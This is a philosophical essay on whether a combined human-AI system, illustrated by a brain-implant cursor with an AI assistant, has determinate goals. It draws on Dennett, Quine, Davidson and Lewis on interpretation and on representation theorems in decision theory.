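# Whether a combined human-AI system has determinate goals

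## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A combined human-AI system, or composite system, is a person and an AI coupled so closely that they produce their behaviour jointly. For example, a paralysed person might use a brain implant to move a cursor towards one of two targets, on the left and right of a screen. Electrodes record activity in the part of the brain that controls movement, and a program called a decoder turns it into a direction for the cursor. Because the decoded direction is noisy, an AI assistant predicts which target the person intends and bends the cursor's path towards it. Suppose the cursor reaches the left target. Both components of the composite, the person and the assistant, contributed to this, and it is not obvious whose goal the composite was pursuing, or whether it had a goal at all.

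The example is a simplified version of implants that researchers have built and tested. The puzzle also matters for proposals that people should merge with advanced AI, since these usually assume that the human's goals would still determine what the combined system does.

At least four explanations fit the attempt. First, the person may have wanted the left target while the assistant only helped, as power steering helps a driver, in which case the goal was the person's. Second, the person's signal may have been too weak to determine a target, and the cursor may have gone left because training had given the assistant a preference for left targets, in which case the goal was the assistant's. Third, the person may have aimed for a particular target and the assistant for a short path to any target, so that the pair pursued a compromise neither would have pursued alone. Fourth, there may have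 been two agents and no shared goal. The person was trying to reach a target, the assistant was trying to make guesses that scored well, and the cursor ended up on the left because both were moving it.

A single attempt cannot distinguish between these explanations. Attempts in which the person wants the right target and the assistant pushes left would be more informative. A component's goal *governs* the composite if the composite's behaviour follows that goal when the components' goals conflict. If the cursor reliably went right in such attempts, that would suggest that the person's goal governs, and if it reliably went left, that the assistant's does. The other two explanations could still fit either result, because a blended goal could give one component more weight, or one of two separate agents could push harder.

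### Three ways of predicting the cursor

Much of the debate about what it takes to have a goal starts from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how someone might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer and described three strategies, which he called stances.

An observer taking the *physical stance* predicts what a system will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For the cursor, this would mean following electrical activity through the neurons, the electrodes and the processor until certain pixels light up. This would work in principle, but in practice there are too many variables to track. The physical stance is most useful when something breaks. For example, a technician who finds a loose wire can predict that the cursor will stay still, whatever anyone wants.

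The *design stance* ignores the physical details and assumes that the system will work as designed. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. An engineer who knows the decoder's rule for turning brain activity into direction, and the assistant's rule for adding a correction, can predict the cursor's path in the same way. Nobody designed the person, but Dennett also allows the stance for hearts and kidneys, so the engineer may also rely on what the brain's movement areas normally do.

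An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs. Suppose the observer assumes that the cursor system wants the left target and knows where that target is. The observer can then predict, without knowing anything about the electrodes or code, that the cursor will follow the target if someone slides it up the screen halfway through the attempt.

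The choice of stance is practical. In Dennett's chess example, the computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning the computer takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance. Dennett noted that one person can switch between them without inconsistency. In the cursor case, an observer can also choose whether to take the intentional stance towards the person, the assistant, or the two together as a single agent. The cases in Dennett's two papers are single systems such as computers, people and clams, so applying the stance to a person and an assistant together extends his account.

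The intentional stance would be worthless if it fitted everything equally well. Dennett raised this worry himself, using a lectern as his example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But the description adds no predictive power, because everybody knew that already. With people and many computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour. The cursor composite includes a person, so it is much closer to those cases than to the lectern.

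Dennett held that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. Beliefs and desires therefore do not exist only in the observer's mind. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. They would miss a real pattern if they failed to notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares. Likewise, someone who could calculate the cursor's path pixel by pixel might still miss that many different paths, from many different patterns of brain activity, would have ended at the same target.

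The beliefs and desires attributed to a system from the intentional stance don't depend on its internal processes. The philosopher Stephen Stich, a critic of Dennett's, illustrates this with one of Dennett's own examples in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011). One robot copies the internal processes of a woman called Mary as closely as you like, and another produces the same outputs from the same inputs by a quite different computation. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs and desires. Similarly, in the cursor example, engineers could replace the assistant's program with a different one that produces identical outputs without changing the composite's goals, understood this way.

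### Policies, utilities, credences and boundaries

Stating the rival explanations exactly requires a few technical terms. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation the system could face. With the cursor in the middle of the screen and the decoded signal pointing weakly left, the composite's policy might give a probability of 0.8 to a step left, 0.15 to a step right and 0.05 to no movement. A complete policy also covers situations that never arise, including those in which the person and the assistant act against each other. It fully describes how the system behaves and would behave, without reference to goals.

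A *utility function* is a numerical statement of a goal. It gives higher numbers to outcomes the system is said to prefer. (Work on machine learning often uses a *reward function* for the same purpose.) A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Put together, they yield a prediction about action. Suppose the assistant's utility function gives 1 to reaching whichever target the person wants and 0 to reaching the other, and its credence that the person wants the left one is 0.7. Weighting each utility by its credence gives

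- steer left: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
- steer right: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

so a rational assistant steers left. It would do the same on an occasion when the person in fact wanted the right target.

The *boundary* separates the system from its environment. If only the person is inside the boundary, the assistant's correction is an outside influence on the person's cursor. If the assistant is inside too, the correction is part of what the system does. The cursor moves the same way in either case, but the choice of boundary changes which actions need explaining.

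An *interpretation* assigns beliefs and goals to a system to explain its behaviour. The four explanations of the cursor's movement are outlines of interpretations, and full versions would specify credences and utilities. An interpretation is *permissible* if no rival is better given the stated evidence and constraints, and several can be permissible at once.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

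Several interpretations may be permissible for either of two reasons. One is *underdetermination*, which means that the available evidence does not show which interpretation is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example. Suppose I know only that you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. I can work out that you did not buy six oranges, but not whether you bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the bag would settle the question, but you bought a definite number of oranges even if you have eaten the fruit and lost the receipt, so that nobody will ever find out.

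The other is *indeterminacy*, where no fact, known or unknown, makes one of the permissible interpretations the true one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a man who is 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no investigation can settle the matter. His height is already known, but there is no fact about where "tall" begins.

Indeterminacy and underdetermination are easy to confuse, and confusing them can lead people to stop looking for an answer that exists. According to the same entry, one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds like asking where tallness begins. In the cursor case, a better recording of the person's brain might show which target the person wanted. If it also showed whose goal the composite was pursuing, the original uncertainty was only underdetermination.

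The philosopher W. V. O. Quine relied on this distinction when he argued that translation between languages is indeterminate, because rival translations can fit everything a speaker says and does. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that all scientific theories go beyond their evidence, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction, since a total theory of nature fixes the facts about tables and trees but still leaves rival translations possible. Quine held that there are no facts about a subject beyond those the physical facts fix, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

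A similar question arises about the cursor, although Quine wrote about language and did not extend his argument to human-AI composites. If an observer knew every physical fact about the person, the implant and the assistant, and still could not tell whose goal the composite was pursuing, no further brain recording could settle the question. Whether anything else could settle it depends on what goals are.

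### The argument for indeterminate goals

The case for saying that some composites have no determinate goal can now be put as an argument with three premises.

1. A system's goals are those it has under the best interpretation of its actual and possible behaviour.
2. For some composite systems, several interpretations tie for best, and they disagree about whose goal the composite pursues.
3. No further fact breaks the tie.

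Therefore, these composite systems have no determinate goal.

Premise 1 is a version of *interpretationism*. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes the general view as, roughly, that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. Dennett held that all it takes for a system to really believe something is for the belief to appear in the best, meaning most predictive, interpretation of that system. The premise makes the same claim about goals. It includes possible behaviour because otherwise two interpretations might tie only because a situation that would distinguish them, such as a conflict between person and assistant, had never come up.

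Philosophers still apply this approach to AI, with reservations. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses Dennett's method to ask whether an AI system is an agent, but expects many people to find the original too interpretivist because it seems to make agency depend on the interpreter. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it, from a supplemented kind that also requires background conditions. One motive for adding conditions is to avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers. Such a condition might also rule out composites, which would then have no goals of their own, rather than several equally good candidates for what their goals are.

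The second premise has a precedent in Dennett's remark that two rival schemes for interpreting a person may be about equally good, and better than any others we can devise. He thought the possibility of radically different but equally warranted interpretations mattered in theory but was "practically negligible" for human beings. For the argument to work, it must be a real possibility for some composites, and the rival interpretations must disagree about whose goal governs. It would not be enough for them to disagree about how much the cursor system values speed if both made the person's goal the governing one.

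As for the third premise, Dennett said there may be "no fact of the matter" about exactly what people believe when they deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. A stronger realist would reply that such people do have particular beliefs, which the intentional stance cannot detect. The corresponding reply about the cursor is that something beyond the behaviour, perhaps in the person's brain, the assistant's code or the history of either, makes one interpretation true. Premise 1 as it stands rules this out, because under it the best interpretation has to account for behaviour and nothing else. Someone who thinks that internal workings or history also help to fix a system's goals can reject premise 1, or amend it and then dispute premise 3.

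The conclusion is only about composites for which there is such a tie. If the person wants the left target on every permissible interpretation of the cursor system, then the person wanted the left target. But there would be no answer to whether the system that moved the cursor there was pursuing the person's goal, the assistant's, some blend of the two, or no single goal.

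## Whether two rival interpretations of one mind can both be right

The argument for indeterminate goals depends on there being equally good interpretations that disagree about something important. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who both started from Quine's work on translation, accepted that a person can have equally good rival interpretations but disagreed about how much this matters. Davidson thought the rivals were harmless variants, like two temperature scales, while Dennett thought they could contradict each other and still be equally good.

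### From translation to interpretation

Quine imagined a linguist meeting a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". She tests this guess by asking "gavagai?" in various situations and noting when the speaker assents. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a rival who writes down "undetached rabbit part" will do equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. The linguist can't rule out this translation by pointing at the ear and then the foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. To ask, she must already have translated the words for "is the same as", and her rival can translate them as "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that neither translation is uniquely correct. In practice he would still choose "rabbit", because communication goes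 more smoothly if the translator treats the speaker as a rational person who sees the world much as she does.

Both translations of "gavagai" make the speaker's sentence true on the same occasions. Quine also made the stronger claim that the same sentence could be true under one translation of a whole theory and false under a rival translation. Davidson and Dennett later disagreed over whether rival interpretations of a mind could differ in much the same way.

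Davidson, who had been Quine's student, extended the problem from words to minds. If the speaker says "gavagai" when a squirrel runs past, perhaps the word covers squirrels, or perhaps he mistook the squirrel for a rabbit. An interpreter has to settle what he means and what he believes together, and his desires too, since what he does depends on both what he believes and what he wants. To get started, Davidson relied on the *principle of charity*, the assumption that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. (David Lewis later worked out a more explicit set of constraints on interpretation.)

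Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, explains why he thinks interpreters can't do without charity. Suppose many people fill in a huge true-or-false questionnaire, and some of them tick "true" for "It is Sunday" and for "If it is Sunday, the shop is shut", but "false" for "The shop is shut". Repeatedly answering this way would be the best evidence that someone has misunderstood the sentences and so doesn't hold the first two beliefs, so we can't simply conclude that he holds them and fails to draw the conclusion. Dennett devised the questionnaire to answer Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, who had argued that attributing beliefs would still be useful if people drew such conclusions only 87% of the time. He replied that nobody could arrive at a figure like that without first identifying each belief separately, which he thinks is impossible.

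### Two scales for one temperature

If interpreters must fit a whole set of beliefs, desires and meanings to a person at once, more than one set may fit. Davidson accepted this but thought it didn't matter. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody infers that its freezing point is unreal or indefinite. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes another of Davidson's examples, about how much someone values three options. If 1, 2 and 3 capture this, so do −17, −2 and +13. In both lists the middle option lies halfway between the other two, and on Davidson's view that is all the numbers had to capture.

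Two theories of what a speaker means might both correctly describe one ability, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius can both correctly describe the same temperature. Pietroski defends this comparison against philosophers who draw a more drastic conclusion from it. There is no fact about which scale is correct, but there can still be a fact about how hot the water is.

The comparison works because a formula converts Celsius readings into Fahrenheit ones, so two people won't disagree about whether the pond will freeze just because they use different scales. Davidson's position therefore depends on whether rival interpretations of a person can always be converted into each other in this way.

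### Two patterns in one set of dots

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that they are not, using pictures made of dots. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots along each row, starting with black, to produce five black bars, a pattern Dennett called *bar code*. It also added random noise, in amounts that varied between pictures. The bars are obvious in some pictures, but the noisiest looks like pure static.

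According to Dennett, a pattern in an image made of dots is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of every dot, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. For a black-and-white image of 900 dots, the full list takes 900 bits, one per dot. The description "bar code, with the following exceptions" is shorter if there are few exceptions. If one dot in a hundred differs from the bar code, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits on average. If one in four differs, it takes about 730, and if half differ, it takes all 900, so the description saves nothing.

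Several descriptions of the same dots may pass this test. Dennett imagined two men, Jones and Brown, who bet on what the next dot will be. Jones bets on a simple pattern such as bar code and allows for a high error rate. Brown has found regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his predictions take so little work that he can make many more bets. He says he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

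Dennett then had Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires, but each simplifies it differently, so their predictions sometimes conflict. In the most serious case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Over many predictions, they are often both right and occasionally both wrong. When they disagree, sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is, and there may be no pattern that either could use to improve his interpretation.

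Dennett argued that even if Ella does kill herself, it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better. Jones expected to make some mistakes and can attribute this one to noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Dennett agreed that a close look at the last moments before her death would have supported Brown. But an observer who looks that closely has given up the intentional stance for the details of how Ella's brain and body work, which both men had chosen to ignore. A similarly close look would also have revealed warning signs of Brown's own mistakes.

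An interpretation can still be plainly wrong. Suppose Jones insists that Ella never meant to die. He says she didn't believe the gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and he then has to explain why she had that fantasy. Dennett considered an interpretation refuted when each excuse needs another to support it. He also thought that a scheme has to make successful predictions, and remarked that although people have got rich by selling astrology, nobody has done so by betting on it.

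Dennett concluded that two interpretations could attribute substantially different beliefs to Ella and predict different behaviour, with no deeper fact to make one of them true. An observer would have to choose between them on practical grounds.

Rival interpretations need not even make different predictions. In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree exactly on what a device will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a fixed table of rules. Both think that it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which cases are the errors. For a simpler example, take a device that accepts the numbers 0 to 3 and gives these results:

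| Input | Output | If it is meant to double | If it is meant to square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | correct | correct |
| 1 | 1 | error | correct |
| 2 | 4 | correct | correct |
| 3 | 6 | correct | error |

Nobody disputes the outputs, and each interpretation has to allow for one error. Dennett held that there is no answer to which Turing machine his device really is. He similarly argued in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993) that a vending machine's rejection of a coin can be an error only because of the purposes of the people who use the machine.

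### Testing the tie

When Jones and Brown disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If their records are equal, each must be right in half of these disagreements, which is no better than tossing a coin. Dennett is therefore right that one success doesn't vindicate Brown, but neither man's record gives us any reason to trust him when they disagree on such questions.

The situation is different when there are many possible answers. Suppose Ella chooses from eight equally popular dishes, and when Jones and Brown disagree, each is right 40% of the time. A guess would be right only 12.5% of the time, so both have learned something about her. Dennett noted that real predictions often have more than two possible outcomes, and these cases best support his claim that both patterns are real.

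Someone can do better by combining the two interpretations. Suppose Jones and Brown each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 900 and are right on 855 of these. They disagree on the other 100, and each is right on 50, so each has 905 correct predictions. Suppose also that a bookmaker accepts stakes of $90.50 and pays a profit of $9.50 for a correct prediction. Jones and Brown would each exactly break even. A third person who bet only when they agreed would win 855 times and lose 45 times, making a profit of $4,050. She can't tell which of them is right when they disagree, but she profits from knowing not to bet in those cases.

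So if the best interpretation were the most profitable method of prediction, neither Jones's nor Brown's would be best. Dennett could reply that the third person has a betting method, not an interpretation, since it doesn't attribute any one set of beliefs and desires to Ella. Similarly, according to *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, rival translation manuals each work separately, but a fusion of two will not in general fit all the facts.

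I find this reply only partly convincing, because there may be a third interpretation, that Ella is torn, which does attribute a single state of mind to her.

A tie between two interpretations is weak evidence of indeterminacy until someone has looked for a better third one. If an interpreter who took Ella to be ambivalent could predict exactly when Jones and Brown disagree, that interpretation would be better than both of theirs, and the determinate answer would be that Ella was of two minds.

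More data might also break the tie. Suppose Brown would win 55% of the disagreements in the long run. After 100 disagreements he would have about 55 wins, give or take 5, which is hard to tell from an even split. After 10,000 he would have about 5,500, give or take 50, which is clearly more than half. Many apparent ties would then be cases of underdetermination that a longer record would settle. Dennett thought ties were rare. In a passage reproduced in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013), he endorses the cryptographer's maxim that anyone who finds one solution to a puzzle has found the only one, and adds that two solutions require special circumstances. But he takes such cases to show that a single solution isn't guaranteed.

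Two interpretations could stay tied through any amount of data only if their long-run accuracy were exactly equal, or if something besides accuracy counted, as simplicity does for Dennett. The result then depends heavily on how much simplicity counts, as the bets on dots show. Suppose Jones is wrong about a quarter of the dots and Brown about 5%, and that Brown's pattern takes 1,000 more bits to state. Brown saves about half a bit per dot on exceptions, so after roughly 1,900 dots his total description is shorter, and his lead keeps growing. He therefore wins if we judge by total length. But Jones's defence was that his predictions take less work, and he saves that work on every bet, so he may never fall behind if we judge by profit per hour.

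"Equally good" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in simplicity. If that weighting is exact, ties would be rare. If a range of weightings is reasonable, ties can be common and can persist as more data come in, because Jones's interpretation is better on some reasonable weightings and Brown's is better on others. The indeterminacy would then come from the vagueness of "best interpretation", much as the vagueness of "tall" leaves some men neither clearly tall nor clearly not.

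### Facts the interpreters might be missing

Some critics think that equal records show only the limits of what Jones and Brown know. In *Dennett's Philosophy*, a review of a collection of essays, Meehan (2001) reports that Timothy Kenyon argued in the collection that the problem lies in our limited knowledge, not in the absence of a fact about what people think. Fodor, who held that beliefs are structures in the brain, would also expect there to be such a fact. Dennett's case for a stable tie assumes that Fodor is wrong about this.

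Ruth Millikan raises a more basic objection, about why predictions from the intentional stance work at all. Suppose some ink marks on a corner of a sheet of paper resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan points out that this gives us no reason to expect the rest of the sheet to resemble the rest of Stockholm, unless we think someone drew a map. Likewise, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if something designed the creature to behave sensibly. Natural selection designed people, and Millikan argues that it must have designed them to be rational in some definite way or set of ways. Poor evidence about that history would not make the history itself indefinite.

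Millikan allows some indeterminacy. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, and a brain state might similarly serve two purposes at once. But she thinks such indeterminacy is local, whereas it would spread through a whole mind if the content of every belief depended on all the others. She also notes that Dennett sometimes says there *may* be no deeper facts to settle an interpretation and sometimes says there *are* none. The case of Ella supports only the weaker claim.

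Millikan's argument is harder to apply to a composite system. She remarks that if the CIA is rational, natural selection surely didn't design it to be, whereas it did design individual people. Natural selection didn't design the pairing of a person with an AI assistant either. Engineers and training shaped the assistant, and evolution and experience shaped the person, but perhaps nothing shaped the pair to pursue one goal. If so, her reason for expecting a definite answer about Ella doesn't apply to the pair.

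Another objection appeals to self-knowledge. Kirk Ludwig argues, against Davidson, that we apply words such as "believe" to other people on the basis of their behaviour but also directly to ourselves. This suggests that there is more to having a belief than fitting a pattern that an interpreter finds useful. If so, it is a real question which of two equally successful interpretations is correct. Ella's own view of what she intends would then matter in a way that Jones's and Brown's records don't capture. The objection has less force for a composite, because the person can report directly what she wants, but it isn't clear that anyone can do this for the pair.

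Jonathan Bennett's view is closer to Dennett's. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he agrees that where no evidence could settle what an animal believes, there is no hidden fact about it. But he thinks inferring thoughts from behaviour is more constrained than Dennett suggests. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry. It may want its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or merely want them to climb a tree. If it also cries out when the useful response would be something other than climbing, only the first explanation accounts for all the cries. Dennett replied that his own constraints already cover this and are "not mild at all". Bennett held that this dispute has nothing to do with how determinate thoughts are, and he didn't claim to know how much indeterminacy there is.

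### Relabelling and real disagreement about the cursor

Neither Davidson nor Dennett discussed a person and an AI acting together, so applying their views to the cursor extends them. Davidson's comparison fits some disagreements exactly. In the earlier example, an engineer who gave the assistant utilities of 1 and 0 got 0.7 for steering left and 0.3 for steering right. A colleague who uses 20 and −10 instead gets 11 and −1, and also predicts that the assistant will steer left. The colleague's numbers are the first engineer's multiplied by 30, minus 10, so both sets describe the same goal and will give the same predictions in every other case.

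Disagreements about whose goal governs are different. Suppose the screen has eight targets, and in 1,000 attempts the person wants one target while the assistant pushes towards another. The cursor reaches the person's target 450 times, the assistant's 450 times and some other target 100 times. An observer who thinks the person's goal governs will be right 45% of the time, and so will one who thinks the assistant's does, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Each observer treats the attempts that the other predicts correctly as noise, and no formula converts one view into the other. Dennett had this kind of case in mind.

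The tests that applied to Ella also apply here. Suppose the cursor reaches the person's target whenever her brain signal is strong and the assistant's target whenever it is weak. An observer who notices this pattern will predict where the cursor goes better than either of the other two observers, and will say that neither goal governs in every conflict.

If there is no such pattern, the two observers might come to agree on the probabilities, 45% for each of the two targets and 10% for the rest. They would make identical predictions but could still disagree about which movements were errors, like the people interpreting Dennett's device. One would still say that the person is in charge, and the other that the assistant is. A follower of Davidson might call this disagreement harmless because their predictions match, but if the difference is only verbal, then the claim that the person is in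 charge is only verbal too.

This argument depends on the cursor reaching the two targets about equally often. If it reached the person's target 700 times and the assistant's 200 times, the view that the person's goal governs would predict much better and be no more complicated, so the two interpretations would not be tied.

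## How beliefs and desires trade off in explaining choices

The rival interpretations of Ella and of the cursor all made mistakes, and a longer record might have shown that one of them made fewer. In some other cases, a longer record would not help. An interpreter who attributes different beliefs to someone can often adjust the desires so that both interpretations predict the same choices every time.

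Suppose Karl can walk home by a steep path, which may be icy, or by a longer road, and he takes the road. Perhaps he thinks ice is unlikely but is terrified of falling: his credence that the path is icy is 0.2, and he regards a fall as 9 times as bad as a needlessly long walk. Or perhaps he thinks ice is likely and minds falling less, with a credence of 0.6 and a fall only 1.5 times as bad. If he would certainly fall on ice, and a needlessly long walk has a cost of 1, the expected costs are:

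| Interpretation | Path | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Ice unlikely, falls terrible | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Ice likely, falls fairly bad | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

On both interpretations, the path's expected loss is 2.25 times the road's, so Karl takes the road. New evidence doesn't show which interpretation is right. Suppose he notices dry ground under a street lamp, which is three times as likely if the path is free of ice as if it is icy. The ratio falls to 0.75 on both interpretations, and both predict that he will now take the path.

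### Lewis's project

In *Radical interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined a person called Karl and asked how all the physical facts about him could alone determine what he believes and desires. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, reconstructs the answer Lewis developed over the next two decades. On this answer, everyday psychology implicitly defines beliefs and desires by their typical causes and effects. When everyday psychology is made systematic, it looks much like decision theory. People choose the option with the highest expected utility, and they learn by *conditionalising*, which means dropping the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scaling up their credences in the rest in proportion.

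An interpretation *fits* Karl if its credences and utilities would justify everything he does, and everything he would have done if he had received different evidence. Lewis argued that if one interpretation fits, many others do too. Elliott illustrates this with three possible worlds that differ in nothing Karl could ever do or perceive. We can imagine that they differ only in what lives on a planet too distant for anyone to observe. Here are two interpretations, using Elliott's numbers:

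| Distant planet | Credence (first) | Value (first) | Credence (rival) | Value (rival) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barren | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Plants only | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Animals | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The three credences add up to 0.6 on both interpretations. The average value, weighted by credence, is (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 7 on the first and also 7 on the rival. None of Karl's options or observations distinguishes between the three possibilities, so only their total credence and average value affect his decisions. Any evidence he receives either rules out all three or leaves their relative credences unchanged. Both interpretations therefore imply the same behavior, although on one he thinks animals are the most likely of the three possibilities and on the other he rules them out.

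The same method produces much stranger results than indeterminacy about a distant planet. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, imagines Karl hitting one end of a seesaw so that some banknotes on the other end fly within reach. The obvious explanation is that he thinks he lives in an ordinary world and wants to be rich in it. On a "bubble" interpretation, Karl thinks that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him and wants to be rich in a world like that, which explains his action equally well. Williams proves that swapping the first interpretation for the second can preserve everything Karl would do, provided that the bubble is large enough to contain all that he perceives and acts on. If fit with his behavior were all that mattered, there would be no fact about whether Karl ever thinks about distant stars or only about a local bubble in which there appear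 to be stars.

Williams's proof at first assumes that an option is worth whatever Karl would expect if he learned that he had taken it. But Lewis preferred *causal decision theory*, on which Karl considers the background conditions he can't affect and averages over them using his present credences. On this theory, exchanging credences and values between individual worlds can change an option's expected utility. In Williams's example, announcing a new tax is worth 10 in an ordinary world and −100 in a bubble surrounded by hellfire. With credences of 0.98 and 0.02, the announcement has an expected utility of 7.8. Exchanging credences and values only between the worlds where the announcement happens raises the credence in hellfire to 0.5, and the expected utility falls to −45. Williams restores the puzzle by exchanging the two background conditions completely, so that the bubble gets all the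 credence of the ordinary world and the values of everything that could happen in it.

Lewis thought such results showed that fit couldn't be the only constraint. He therefore treated some beliefs and desires as *ineligible*, or at least less eligible than others, because they would be unreasonable or unintelligible in someone who had lived Karl's life. His examples, collected in Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, include a basic craving for a saucer of mud and an expectation that unexamined emeralds will be "grue". (Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then.) Elliott thinks these restrictions mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well.

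The remedy deals plausibly with the bubble, since Karl's life gives him no reason to believe in one. It helps less with the icy path, because neither interpretation is bizarre. If Karl had walked the path on a hundred similar nights and found ice on twenty of them, a credence of 0.2 would be more reasonable than 0.6. But if he has just moved to the area, both credences may be reasonable, and then both views of how much he minds falling are reasonable too.

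### What a representation theorem proves

An obvious way to find out whether Karl thinks the path is icy is to offer him a bet, in which he chooses between $10 if it is icy and $10 if it isn't. If his credence in ice is 0.2, he should bet against it, and if his credence is 0.6, he should bet on it.

A *representation theorem* generalises this method. It starts with a person's preferences among options and assumes that they obey certain axioms. For example, if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage both proved such theorems. If the axioms hold, exactly one combination of credences and utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit for the utilities, gives expected utilities that rank the options as the person does. Many philosophers have concluded that choices can, in principle, completely determine a person's beliefs and desires.

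But the bet reveals Karl's credence only if $10 is worth the same to him whether or not the path is icy. Suppose $10 is worth six times as much to him when there is no ice. With a credence of 0.6 in ice, he compares 0.6 × 1 with 0.4 × 6 and bets against ice, as he would with a credence of 0.2 and equal values. The two earlier values for a fall, 9 times and 1.5 times as bad as a long walk, also differ by a factor of six. An interpreter who thinks Karl expects ice can therefore explain both his bet and his walk by supposing everything matters less to him on icy nights.

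Savage's theory excludes such interpretations by assuming that an outcome has the same value whatever the state of the world. An interpreter could try to guarantee this by describing outcomes more finely, so that "$10 on an icy night" and "$10 on an ice-free night" are different outcomes, each with a fixed value. But Savage's proof also requires an act for every way of assigning an outcome to each state. These include *constant acts*, which produce the same outcome in every state. One of them would have to give Karl "$10 on an ice-free night" even if the night is icy, which is impossible.

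So the uniqueness result depends on the interpreter describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything Karl cares about, but coarsely enough for Savage's acts to be possible. Elliott points out that this is easier for people who care about very few things, whereas most of us care about many. Schwarz (2012), in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, thinks the crucial issue is how acts and outcomes are individuated. If an outcome is a complete way for the world to turn out, no two acts can have the same outcome, because the resulting worlds differ in which act Karl chose.

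Even where the axioms hold, the theorems start from preferences, and an interpreter has to infer those from choices. Interpreters usually assume that someone prefers one option to another if he would choose it if those were the only two options. Elliott gives a counterexample in *Radical Misinterpretation*. Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to continue and let the other rider go round him, and least of all to stop. Now suppose that he can't change lanes. If he doesn't know this, he will still try to. If he finds out, he may suppose that the other cyclist can't change lanes either, and so he may stop. An interpreter would then conclude that Karl prefers stopping to continuing, although in the original situation he preferred continuing.

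So removing an option tends to change what Karl believes, and he then chooses based on his new beliefs. Elliott concludes that the underdetermination is worse than Lewis's argument showed. The rival interpretations in Lewis's argument differed only on things that didn't affect Karl's evidence or behaviour, but Karl's choices often don't settle even how he ranks his own options.

### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

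Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that needs no constant acts. Karl has both a credence and a value for each proposition, such as that the path is icy. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their credences, or roughly how welcome it would be as news. Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory, but the theorem doesn't single out one set of credences. Let *C* and *V* be credences and values that fit Karl's preferences, with *V* scaled so that a proposition certain to be true has value 0. As Schwarz explains, the following then fit as well:

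- *C'*(*X*) = *C*(*X*)(1 + *kV*(*X*))
- *V'*(*X*) = *V*(*X*)(1 + *k*) / (1 + *kV*(*X*))

Here *k* can be any constant for which 1 + *k* is positive and 1 + *kV*(*X*) is positive for every proposition.

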